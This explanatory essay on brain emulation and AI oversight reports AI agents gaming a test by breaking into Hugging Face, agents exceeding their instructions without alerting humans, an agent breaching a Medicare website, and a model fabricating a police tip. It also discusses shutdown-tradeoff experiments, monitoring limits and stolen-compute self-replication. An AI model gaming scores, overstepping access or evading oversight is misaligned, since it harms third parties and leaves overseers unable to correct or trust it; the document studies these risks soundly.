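If a is 20% and e is 5%, emulations have to bring the later risk below 15.8% to be worth having. Suppose success would bring the later risk down to 10%, but a failed attempt would raise the original 20% to 21% by speeding up brain-like AI. The attempt would then reduce the overall risk only if it had more than about a 15% chance of succeeding. These numbers are invented, but people who agree about the dangers of AI can still disagree about emulation, because a small difference in the estimated chance of success can change the answer.

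That chance now looks very low, because trained AI is so far ahead. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* concludes that by the time human emulations arrive, other AI will do almost any mental work better and more cheaply. Tallinn made a similar point at the 2019 workshop, saying that little could have been done to help horses compete with cars.

Emulations could still matter if governments agreed to a long enough pause in developing more advanced AI. Salamon mentions a related possibility, in which AI that people can partly control helps to build emulations, and the emulations then work on more advanced AI. The memo's author gives only a 1% chance that emulations would be useful and countries would also agree on a pause.

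The author also estimates how much it would help to spend money on emulation now. Suppose that a pause is equally likely to collapse in any month, that it lasts L months on average, and that emulations take T months to build. If earlier research makes them ready Δ months sooner, the extra chance that they arrive before the pause ends is about:

(Δ/L) × e^(−T/L)

Here e is the constant, about 2.718. By the memo's estimate, spending $100 million before advanced AI arrives would save about 0.3 months out of 12. The formula gives the largest extra chance, only 0.9%, when the average pause also lasts 12 months. The money makes less difference if the pause is much shorter, because the emulations wouldn't be ready either way, or much longer, because they would be ready in time without it.

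## How would a large group of copies act?

Copies of one mind would start out wanting the same things, so they could trust one another more easily than strangers can. A large group of them might be unusually loyal and hard to divide, but every member would share any fault in the original. Nobody has seen a group of copied people, but groups of AI agents offer some evidence. In July 2026, about 700 of them, nearly all running the same model, joined an attack on another company.

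### Why copies might put the group first

A thousand people who work for one employer have a thousand different sets of ambitions. Shulman argues that emulations could avoid this problem, in four steps:

1. Copies that start from one snapshot share its motives, loyalties and temperament.
2. Frequent restarts from that snapshot keep the group's aims from drifting.
3. Restarts work best if the copies accept deletion, so groups whose members accept it outcompete groups whose members don't.
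4. Most emulations therefore end up in groups whose members will sacrifice themselves for shared aims. Shulman calls such a group a *superorganism*, a word biologists use for ant colonies.

It is doubtful whether a copied person would agree to be deleted. Shulman points to the philosopher Derek Parfit, who argued that what matters in survival is the continuation of your memories and character, by whatever means. In a survey of philosophers, more than a third accepted or leaned towards the view that a person would survive having their body destroyed and an identical one built elsewhere. Slightly fewer thought the person would die.

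That question was about a person's own future, though, while a copy facing deletion would have to care about other copies that are already running. Some people might see deletion as no worse than forgetting a drunken evening. Others might see it as death but accept it for a cause, as some soldiers do. Shulman adds that even someone who cares only about their own future selves has a reason to make those selves loyal to one another. If A is about to become B and C, and cares about both equally, A will want B and C to care about each other.

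Most people would probably refuse to be copied, but an owner needs only one volunteer who is skilled enough, because that person can be copied a million times.

Loyalty would pay because it removes the temptation to let others do the work. Suppose 1,000 copies share their earnings equally, and one of them can do an extra task that costs it $10 and earns the group $50. A selfish copy would receive only 5 cents of the $50, so it wouldn't bother. If a task earns B, costs c and the group has n members, a selfish member does it only if:

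B/n > c

A loyal member acts whenever the group would gain more than the member would lose. Sotala calls this "perfect co-operation", because the group also doesn't have to spend effort checking whether everyone is doing their share.

### Why the copies would earn so little

Competition would decide how strongly the market favoured emulations that accept deletion, and Hanson expects it to be fierce. He told Gizmodo that once people can make emulation hardware quickly and in large amounts, the wage for each type of job must fall to about:

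wage = h + T/n + e

Here h is the cost of running the emulation, T is the cost of training one for the job, and n is the number of trained copies that share the training cost. The last term, e, is the extra amount needed to persuade a second emulation to compete for the work.

Suppose hardware costs $10 an hour, training costs $1 million and each copy works 50,000 hours in its career. If the owner makes only one copy, that copy has to earn $30 an hour to cover these costs. If 1,000 copies share the training cost, each has to earn only $10.02. Owners would keep making copies until the wage fell to about that level.

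Hanson thinks almost all wages would fall to no more than about four times the cost of hardware by the time 1,000 scanned people were competing for jobs. Economists call this Malthusian, after Thomas Malthus, who argued in 1798 that population growth keeps wages near the minimum needed to live. A post on the economics site Econlib points out that Malthus's model has failed for humans for centuries but could work for minds that people can copy like software.

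The argument holds only if several suppliers compete and hardware becomes far cheaper than it is today. It would also fail if governments restricted copying, but Hanson thinks they would need strong global co-operation and a lot of surveillance to enforce a limit.

Low wages wouldn't necessarily make the group poor. Sotala notes that a million copies who each earn very little could control great wealth if they pooled their earnings. A superorganism could also keep wages up by agreeing to make fewer copies. Selfish copies would each be tempted to break that agreement, just as they would be to skip the $50 task.

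### Loyal armies and honest inspectors

A dictator today depends on thousands of soldiers and officials, some of whom may refuse an order. Shulman suggests that a government could instead fill its army, police and civil service with copies of one trusted emulation, and regularly replace them with fresh copies from the same snapshot before their views changed. It could also assign each resident a copy to watch them. Such a force could protect a democratic constitution or keep a tyranny in power indefinitely, depending on who chose the snapshot and what they wanted.

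Superorganisms might also be more willing to go to war. Shulman imagines two powers, each able to destroy the other in a surprise attack but certain to lose 90% of its own population in the retaliation. For selfish individuals, attacking means a 90% chance of death. A superorganism could use what it captured to build new hardware and replace its lost members, so it might think the war worth fighting.

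Computer attacks would also change the reasons for war. In *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, Bostrom and Shulman (2023) point out that an attacker who kills a human population destroys much of what makes the country productive, while one who replaces a digital population with its own copies keeps the machines running and takes what they produce.

Copies could also help keep the peace. Countries often can't agree to ban a dangerous technology because they won't let each other's inspectors look around freely. Shulman proposes joint teams made up of copies from each side. Everyone could check the software protecting them, and the inspectors could send only short, public messages, which would leave little room for secret codes. After each inspection, the team would return to its saved state and forget what it had seen, so neither side could use it to spy. Any member could still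 raise the alarm about a violation.

Elections would be harder to protect. If a party could copy its most reliable voter 100,000 times, it could win any close election. Bostrom and Shulman conclude that a democracy would have to either regulate the creation of such minds or give up one vote per person.

### Hanson's case for rival clans

Hanson doubts that shared values would bring nearly so much unity. In *Shulman On Superorgs*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, he argues that the members of a group can agree completely on their goals and still coordinate badly. Families and small firms often share values closely, while nations and species rarely do, which suggests that agreement gets harder to reach as groups grow.

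A group that keeps restarting its copies from one snapshot loses what they have learned, so they can't become specialists. The group could instead let one copy spend years on tax law and another on bridge design, but nobody knows how to merge what they have learned into a single mind. The best all-rounder may be worse at each job than that job's best specialist. Hanson also suspects that breeding minds for loyalty would make them less mentally agile.

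He thinks property, contracts and trade could provide most of the benefits more easily. Before being copied, an emulation could agree that each copy would start with a certain amount of money and end when it could no longer pay for its hardware. The emulation would have to accept death somewhat, but it wouldn't have to be devoted to a group. Emulations would need property rights anyway to protect themselves from copies of other people, and extending those rights to their own copies would take little extra effort.

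In the world Hanson describes, all the copies of one person form a clan, and the 1,000 most productive clans earn most of the wages. Members trust their clan more than people now trust their families or identical twins. Clans borrow money together, share legal liability and negotiate wages as a group. They also favour their own members, so an expert's opinion is less reliable when it concerns a fellow member. Clans form shifting alliances that compete for control of cities and companies.

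Hanson thinks strong central rule would be easier to maintain than it is now, because a leader could run faster than everyone else and put short-lived copies of themselves in sensitive posts. He disagrees with Shulman mostly about scale. He expects organisations somewhat larger than today's, but not one that governs the world.

History supports Hanson's view, but it is an imperfect guide because no one in the past could copy a loyal general. Rival clans seem the more likely outcome as long as no group gets far ahead. With the economy doubling every few weeks, though, a small advantage in growth could become a decisive military advantage within a year or two. A superorganism could also endanger the people of a city it policed without ruling the world.

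### The same flaw in every copy

Copies made from one snapshot share its faults as well as its virtues. Suppose 1,000 guards each have a 1% chance of falling for a particular trick. If they are different people whose mistakes are independent, about ten will fall for it, and the other 990 can respond. If they are identical copies in identical situations, the average is still ten, but there is a 99% chance that none will fall for it and a 1% chance that all of them will.

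Real copies would differ a little, because each would have had different experiences. They would still be easier to attack than a mixed group. Someone who stole one copy could try thousands of tricks on it in private, then use a trick that worked against all the others.

Copies would also be easier to repair. If their owner found a fault in one and corrected the snapshot, every later copy would be free of it. With 1,000 different minds, the owner would have to find and correct 1,000 sets of faults. Copying is therefore safest when the owner has time to test a mind thoroughly before relying on it, and when a first failure wouldn't be a disaster.

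Having copies check one another's work wouldn't help much, because they would tend to miss the same things, as they do when solving problems. A copy working as a guard wouldn't report another copy for taking a bribe if it saw nothing wrong with bribery.

AI agents also seem too willing to believe others like themselves. In *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026), language models showed their strongest favouritism towards a consensus of AI peers. Lei, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave agents different identities in *Truth or Tribe* and found that they accepted wrong answers much more often from similar peers than from dissimilar ones. The favouritism got stronger as the reasoning got harder. When AI agents agree, they may therefore share a mistake that they all started with or picked up from one another.

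### The break-in of July 2026

In early July 2026, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on a test of their ability to break into software. The company meant to keep them isolated from one another, but about 1,200 found a way to communicate and sent more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week. About 700 took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

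Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt spent six days at OpenAI reconstructing these events for METR (*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, 2026). About 95% of the agents involved were instances of one unreleased research model. The rest ran GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available.

The attack began as an attempt to cheat. Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible to complete as instructed, so they looked for another way to get a passing score. They hoped that Hugging Face's systems would contain clues about how the test was scored. Of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, 97 showed an interest in the scoring, and it seemed to be the main motive for about 60. About 30 mainly wanted solutions or records of other agents' attempts. Only 21 mentioned helping their peers.

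Nobody had told the agents how to organise, but within hours they were sharing results and dividing up the work. One agent inherited another's notes and later directed hundreds of others. The group also developed rules for pausing another agent's work or vetoing a plan. When one agent asked whether it could email a stranger to ask for access to some data, another objected that this would be manipulative, and the first agent dropped the idea.

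The rules didn't always work. One agent announced a risky plan, allowed about 40 seconds for objections and went ahead when none came. Others interfered with work that a colleague had asked them to leave alone. These agents had closely related goals and mostly ran the same model, but they still got in each other's way, much as Hanson would predict.

Some agents also took risks for the group by volunteering for experiments that would probably make them fail their own tasks but that the others could learn something useful from. Recruiters looked for agents that had nearly used up their allotted running time and sometimes pressured them to take part. One volunteer still had a very large allowance left and hesitated before agreeing.

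This looks a lot like Shulman's superorganism, but many of the volunteers had little to lose, because they were about to stop running or believed they had already ruined their own chances. The agent that had proposed one kind of experiment cancelled its own attempt shortly before finishing because it judged the risk to its score too high.

Of the 533 agents active in the group while the attack was growing, more than 90% quickly joined it, although many had noted that it was outside their instructions. Wijk and colleagues describe only one that refused entirely. They found between three and six that considered alerting a human, but none that did.

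The whole effort was also based on the agents' false belief that the scoring system would check the record of their work and reject answers they had got by cheating. OpenAI's system made no such check. The agents had already worked out how to produce correct answers and could have got full marks by handing them in, without attacking anyone. It is hard to say how much of the error came from sharing a model, because the agents had also read the same description of the test, and newcomers learned the false belief from those already there.

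The investigators had a similar problem, because there was too much material to read themselves and they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack, to analyse most of it. It often adopted the point of view of the agent it was studying. Wijk and colleagues found no sign that it had lied to them, but they couldn't rule it out. They checked samples by hand, and the broad outline of events is well supported, but their account of the agents' motives is less certain.

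The break-in is strong evidence that large numbers of instances of one model can quickly organise around a goal that nobody gave them. Why they co-operated is harder to establish. Perrault and Wilder (2026), in *Identity, Incentives, and Cooperative Behavior for AI*, point out that the agents may have helped because they cared about the group for its own sake, because others had similar goals, or because similar agents find it easy to work together. An agent that cares about its group should keep helping when its interests conflict with the group's, while one that helps only because their goals match should stop.

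The incident is a poor guide to how emulations would behave. A researcher told the investigators that the agents had been trained to collaborate in some situations, which could explain much of what they did. Their runs were also due to end soon regardless of what they did. A copied person would have a lifetime of private attachments and probably a fear of death, so they might be much less willing to sacrifice themselves for the group. But copies of the same person would also remember the same childhood and friends, which might give them stronger reasons to trust one another than the agents had.

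### Do AI models favour their own copies?

Perrault and Wilder tested this in a simulated world where each AI model had to earn enough credits to pay its running costs or be shut down. They gave each model choices that affected both its own credits and another model's, and varied what they told it about the other model.

GPT-5.6 Sol was often willing to be shut down if this earned 10,000 credits for what the researchers called its "continuation", which had the same memory of events. It was almost never willing to do this for a "fork", although the two descriptions differed only in that word. GLM 5.3, from a Chinese company, behaved in a broadly similar way.

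Claude Fable 5.1 was generous to nearly everyone, and usually accepted its own shutdown to keep another model running, whether or not that model was a copy. It was less generous to a model that spent its spare credits on video games. When the researchers said they would repeat the test many times and judge a model by its average score, Fable began to favour its own copies, while GPT-5.6 Sol and GLM became more selfish. Perrault and Wilder warn that small changes in the instructions can greatly alter this behaviour, and the models could probably tell that the world wasn't real.

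In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players each choose whether to co-operate. In one version, each gets $3 if both co-operate and $1 if neither does, while a player who betrays a co-operative partner gets $5 and leaves the partner with nothing. Betrayal pays better whatever the other player does. But if the other player is your exact copy and will choose as you do, you seem to be choosing between $3 for co-operating and $1 for betraying. Philosophers disagree about whether that reasoning is sound, because your choice doesn't cause your copy's choice.

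With a less than perfect copy, the answer depends on how likely it is to make the same choice. Call this probability b, and suppose the other player otherwise does the opposite. Co-operating is then better on average if:

3b > b + 5(1 − b)

This is true when b is above about 71%. Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues gave nine models a similarity score for the other player and let them play once (*Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, 2026). Without a score, every model but the oldest betrayed its partner almost every time. Six of the nine reached full co-operation at a score somewhere between 60% and 80%, and always co-operated at 100%. GPT-5.4 mini never co-operated, even when told that the other player was completely similar. Claude Haiku 4.5 co-operated most at 80% and not at all at the highest scores.

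The models' written reasoning suggests that they mostly co-operated out of self-interest. This kind of co-operation also gets weaker in large groups. In the theory that Kundu and colleagues propose, a player in a stable group of n may fall short of the best shared outcome by as much as:

R × (1 − bⁿ⁻¹)

With two players who are 99% similar, the possible shortfall is 1% of R, the difference between a player's best and worst possible results. With 100 such players it is 63% of R, so a large group of near-copies might need rules or a manager to work together well.

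Experiments on larger groups suggest that AI agents respond more to what they know about one another than to being copies of the same model. Long and Teplica (2025), in *The AI in the Mirror*, found that models changed how much they co-operated when told they were playing against themselves. Del Giudice, Palma and colleagues (2026), in *Prompted Identity Degrades Cooperation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, asked groups of 9 to 25 agents to agree on a leader or on whom to remove. When the agents could see one another's model family, they split into factions by family, and the success rate fell from 96% to 81%.

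The factions followed the labels even when the researchers shuffled the labels to make them false or replaced them with colours. The factions disappeared when there were no labels.

*Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group* (Chen, 2026) traces this favouritism to imitation. Agents favoured their own group after seeing its members favour each other. The favouritism almost vanished when they saw members treat everyone equally, and they favoured the other group when they saw members do so. The stronger models also gave more weight to an individual's record than to its group.

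Operators may therefore be able to discourage agents from taking sides by hiding labels and showing them examples of fair treatment. But if agents trust a label, an outsider can win their trust by using it. After one agent in the July attack accidentally impersonated another, some agents began signing their messages with a cryptographic key so that others could verify the sender. At least one agent still acted on a signed message without checking the signature.

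## Could people notice and correct such a system in time?

People could probably stop a digital mind in time if they had set up an automatic way to do so and still controlled the computers it ran on. They would do much worse if they had to notice a problem, discuss it and then act. In 2026, two leading AI companies each took about two months to discover that one of their models had misused a public body's website.

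### What happens overnight

If a team leaves the office at 5 pm and comes back at 9 am, a mind running at 100 times human speed gets 1,600 subjective hours in those 16 hours, or 40 working weeks. From Friday evening to Monday morning it gets 6,400, which is more than three working years. At five times human speed, about the most an emulation could reach on today's chips, it gets 80 hours overnight, or two working weeks.

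A mind that never sleeps is hard to supervise even if it thinks at human speed. When everyone in a company goes home, the work stops, so a manager can read the day's reports the next morning before anyone acts on them. A sleepless mind keeps working through nights and weekends, so if the office is open for 40 of the week's 168 hours, 76% of the mind's activity happens while nobody is there.

If n copies run day and night at a speed-up of s, one reviewer working 40 hours a week can check everything only by getting through r hours of their work in each hour of reading, where:

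r = 168 × s × n / 40 = 4.2 × s × n

For one mind at human speed, r is 4.2, meaning it does 4.2 hours of work for every hour a reviewer works. That is often manageable, because checking finished work usually takes less time than doing it. At 100 times human speed, r is 420, and a reviewer who can check ten hours of work in an hour would see only 2.4% of it. Reviewers working in shifts around the clock would lower r only to 100, because shifts cover the nights but don't offset the mind's speed.

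Once something goes wrong, the mind has this long before anyone stops it:

subjective time = s × (time to notice + time to decide + time to act)

Suppose an alarm goes off as soon as the system does something wrong, an engineer takes ten minutes to understand the problem, and getting permission to shut the system down takes another five. A mind running at 100 times human speed would have 25 subjective hours to act. If a program could detect the problem, diagnose it and authorize the shutdown in one second, the mind would have less than two subjective minutes. Many harmful plans would still be limited by how fast things happen in the physical world, but a computer attack might not be.

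### Five seconds in 2010

Financial markets already face this problem because trading programs act much faster than people. In the flash crash of 6 May 2010, American share prices plunged within minutes and recovered most of the loss almost as quickly.

FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* reports that a fund manager's program sold about 35,000 E-Mini contracts, whose value follows the S&P 500 index of large American companies, between 2.32 and 2.45 pm. The program sold in proportion to how much everyone else was trading, whatever the price, so it sold faster when trading became frantic. Investors trying to reduce their holdings sold about 80,000 contracts in all, 13 times the level of the previous three days, while those trying to add to theirs bought only about 50,000.

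At 28 seconds past 2.45, the Chicago exchange's computers stopped trading in the E-Mini for five seconds. Many traders leave stop-loss orders, which sell automatically once the price falls to a chosen level. Each sale can push the price down far enough to set off the next. FIA, a futures industry trade body, explains that the exchange accepts new orders during the pause and matches them against the waiting stop-loss orders. This gives buyers a chance to come in before the price falls further. After the pause, the E-Mini steadied and began to rise.

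Five seconds is barely long enough for a person to read the new price. The exchange could act that quickly only because people had chosen the trigger in advance and had a computer apply it. Selling pressure eased right after the pause, but this doesn't prove that the pause ended the crash. The market stayed fragile, with far fewer orders waiting than before.

The pause didn't correct the program, which kept selling into the rising market until 2.51. It also didn't cover other markets, and a second shortage of buyers, this time in individual shares, began at about 2.45. American regulators took much longer to work out what had happened, publishing preliminary findings after 12 days and final ones after 147, according to the CFTC's page *STAFF REPORT ON MAY 6, 2010 MARKET EVENTS* (2010).

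Operators of a digital mind could copy the exchange's approach of stopping first and looking for the cause later. But to a mind running at 100 times human speed, five seconds would feel like more than eight minutes. Operators would have to pause the mind itself, because if only the market stopped, the mind would gain more from the pause than people would. They would also need a trigger. The exchange could watch a price, but there is no single number operators could watch to tell when a digital mind has started to do something wrong.

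### How long did it take to find out?

On 19 June 2026, Australian time, an OpenAI agent broke into a website that publishes statistics about Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), someone had asked the agent to research medical spending. The agent first tried and failed to get unpublished data from another health agency, then retrieved both public and non-public data from the Medicare site. OpenAI later told the government that it had found no evidence that the agent reached patients' records.

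After its agents attacked Hugging Face in July, OpenAI reviewed billions of earlier runs and found the breach. Its security team had documented the case by 12 August and emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, on 10 September.

The second case began late on 18 July, when Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 sent Philadelphia police a made-up tip about an unsolved murder. Anthropic had told the model to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that the instructions prohibited logging in, buying things or submitting anything destructive, but not filling in forms. The model wrote that it remembered seeing someone who matched the description, although the page contained no description.

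The tip went to spam and never reached a detective. Anthropic found it in its own test logs on 28 September, according to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026). Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police learned of it only when the company told them on 7 October.

| | Time to detect | Time to tell those affected | Total |
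|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare website | Up to 54 days | At least 29 days | 83 days |
| False police tip | 72 days | 9 days | 81 days |

A mind running at 100 times human speed would live through almost 23 years in 83 days. A sleepless mind at ordinary speed would get 1,992 hours in that time, about a year of full-time work for one person.

Both companies were slow to detect the incidents, even though the evidence was in their own records from the start. Neither the agency nor the police found the problem themselves. The harm was small in both cases, which probably made it easier to miss, and the much larger attack on Hugging Face became public within about three weeks. But these figures leave out any incidents that are still undiscovered, so the true average time to detection is probably longer.

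OpenAI was also much slower than Anthropic to tell anyone. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026) reports that the company said it meant to give a detailed account once its investigation was complete. OpenAI now says it should have shared its preliminary findings sooner. Australia's prime minister complained that the company took too long, according to ABC News' *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (2026). Philadelphia police called the delay in their case "unacceptable".

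The Australian government then added to the delay. OpenAI had emailed a public inbox that staff checked once a day, so nobody read the message for almost 36 hours. The cybersecurity team began testing the claim after the weekend and confirmed it on 15 September. The prime minister's office heard about it nine days after the email arrived.

A company can detect problems sooner by searching its records more often and more thoroughly. If it already knows about a problem and hasn't told anyone, better monitoring won't help, but a legal deadline for reporting might. Australia's government plans AI safety legislation for 2027, the year after the breach. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* compares slow political institutions to Treebeard, the walking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to say hello to another tree.

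### Pausing, logging and restoring

People could pause a digital mind, which they can't do to one another. No subjective time would pass for the mind while it was paused, so a committee could take a month to decide what to do with it without giving it time to prepare, however fast it normally runs.

Operators could also bring back the nightly pause. A mind running at 100 times human speed does 40 subjective hours of work in 24 minutes. Operators could run it for 24 minutes a day and leave people the rest of the day to check its work, so it would never get more than one working week ahead of them. But a competitor who skipped the checking and ran the same system all day would get 60 times as much work from it.

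Records are another advantage. A person who sent the police a false anonymous tip might never be identified, but more than two months later Anthropic could still find the exact words Claude had written. Operators can also return a digital mind to a snapshot from before it went wrong. To do that, they need to know when the fault began, have a snapshot from before then, and find and pause every running copy.

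Restoring a mind doesn't undo what it has already done. If Anthropic had restarted the model the next morning, the false tip would still have been in the police's records. Pausing a mind can also cause harm. If a hospital used a digital mind to manage its patients' medicines, the staff might reasonably hesitate to switch it off after only one suspicious message.

Fast systems can help with the reading. In July 2026, after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic began reviewing its own security tests. It described the review nine days later in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*. In all three incidents, Claude had got into another organisation's real systems.

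Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains how that first search missed a fourth case. The company had searched about 141,000 transcripts, or records of what a model did, but had overlooked a set in which Claude also had internet access. In August, staff came across that set, which contained a break-in from January. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The wider search found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

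One person spending a minute on each of the 9.2 million flagged transcripts would need 77 working years. Without AI, Anthropic could have checked only a small sample.

Claude was checking the work of other versions of Claude, so it might miss a fault they all share. The search found the four known incidents again, which shows that it could recognise that kind of problem, but this is weaker evidence that it could recognise problems nobody had thought of. Anthropic found the false police tip 19 days after publishing these results.

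Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) notes that the tip was a much milder problem than a break-in. The company still turned off live internet access for all its internal tests until it could confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour. This order is sensible because it stops the models from doing more harm while people work out how to watch them.

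### What if someone steals the computers?

Operators can pause a mind only on computers they control. Eckersley and Sandberg think the danger of emulation depends heavily on whether attackers or defenders have the advantage in computer security, and they are especially concerned about the theft of computing power. They consider emulation comparatively safe if owners can protect their processors, but more likely to destabilise relations between countries if processors are easy to steal.

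Stolen computing power matters more once minds can run on it, because a digital mind that takes over a data centre can fill it with copies of itself, and those copies can take over more computers. *Link; Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?*, a forum post about the paper, describes one of the paper's scenarios, "The Attacker Always Wins", as disturbing.

A simple model shows how much depends on the defenders. Suppose each stolen copy captures enough computing power every week to start g more copies, and defenders then recover a share d of all the stolen machines. The number of stolen copies is multiplied each week by:

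(1 + g)(1 − d)

If each copy adds one more a week (g = 1), the number of copies falls only if defenders recover more than half the machines each week. Suppose there are ten stolen copies at the start. If defenders recover 60% a week, fewer than one copy is left after 11 weeks. If they recover only 40%, there are about 130,000 after a year, assuming there is enough hardware to steal. A fairly small difference in security could therefore decide whether people regain control.

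A brain emulation would be hard to hide on stolen hardware because it would need about 20,000 of today's chips. A leading AI model needs only 8 to 16, so the danger of hidden systems applies much sooner to trained AI.

Whether researchers should publish their work also depends on computer security. If computers can be made secure, Eckersley and Sandberg think open research would make emulation safer. Many groups would then have the technology at about the same time, so no one country or company would get far ahead, and outsiders could look for faults in the software. Without that security, openness may be more dangerous, because anyone who seized a data centre would already have the software to run on it.

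They tentatively favour openness, including free software that anyone can inspect and change, because they see some reason to think computers can be secured. They also suggest that emulation may be safer if people can scan brains before neuroscientists fully understand them, because more emulations would then exist at the start. This would presumably make it harder for copies of one person, or of a few people, to dominate. They are less confident in this prediction because it depends more on the scenario.

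The events of 2026 make their case for openness look weaker than it did in 2013. AI agents broke into several companies' systems that year, some of them during tests meant to keep them isolated, and OpenAI's best model can find flaws that nobody knew about. Defenders can use the same models to find and repair flaws first, which could shift the balance in their favor. Until that happens, publishing the software for a working human emulation would be an irreversible risk.

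### Slowing down on purpose

Developers can also give people more time by building new systems more slowly. On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that the announcement followed a September essay in which he called for a slowdown.

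*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei's reasons for the pause. Anthropic wanted time to protect the model better against theft and to improve its alignment, meaning how well its aims match what its developers intend. Amodei wrote that no incident had prompted the delay. He called six weeks "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A commenter on the post adds that Anthropic is moving a significant number of researchers from making models more capable to making them safer.

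A developer could also wait, say, 14 days before using each new model for research into making AI more capable. This would give staff a chance to find faults in the model before it helps build the next one.

Fourteen days would not have been long enough to find either the Medicare breach or the false tip at the speed the companies worked in 2026. But those faults were found in a search through old records, and people find problems faster when they are checking one new model. Anthropic's July review took only nine days, though it missed the break-in from January. During a two-week wait, people would probably find obvious faults, but not one that appears only after months of use.

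A six-week delay at one company may postpone dangerous capabilities by much less than six weeks, because its rivals are close behind and one of them might develop those capabilities first.

The delay could still be worthwhile. If Anthropic uses the six weeks to make its model harder to steal, that could prevent a disaster even if dangerous capabilities arrive almost as soon as they would have otherwise.

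Many developers would have to slow down together to gain years instead of weeks. The AI Futures Project, a non-profit research group, wants to delay superintelligence until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). Its researchers don't think people can prevent superintelligence, but they think the world could use the delay to prepare.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, reviews the principles Amodei proposes for legislation. One is a speed limit meant to keep AI from fully taking over the work of improving itself. Another would place outside evaluators inside AI companies, with the same kind of access as employees. These evaluators could reduce delays in disclosure if they were free to report what they saw. They might have known about the Medicare breach by 12 August, four weeks before the Australian government did.

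A speed limit in one country would give people only limited extra time. Amodei writes that American models are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones, so if only the Americans slowed down, they could lose their lead within about a year. A longer delay would need an international agreement and inspectors to check that everyone followed it.
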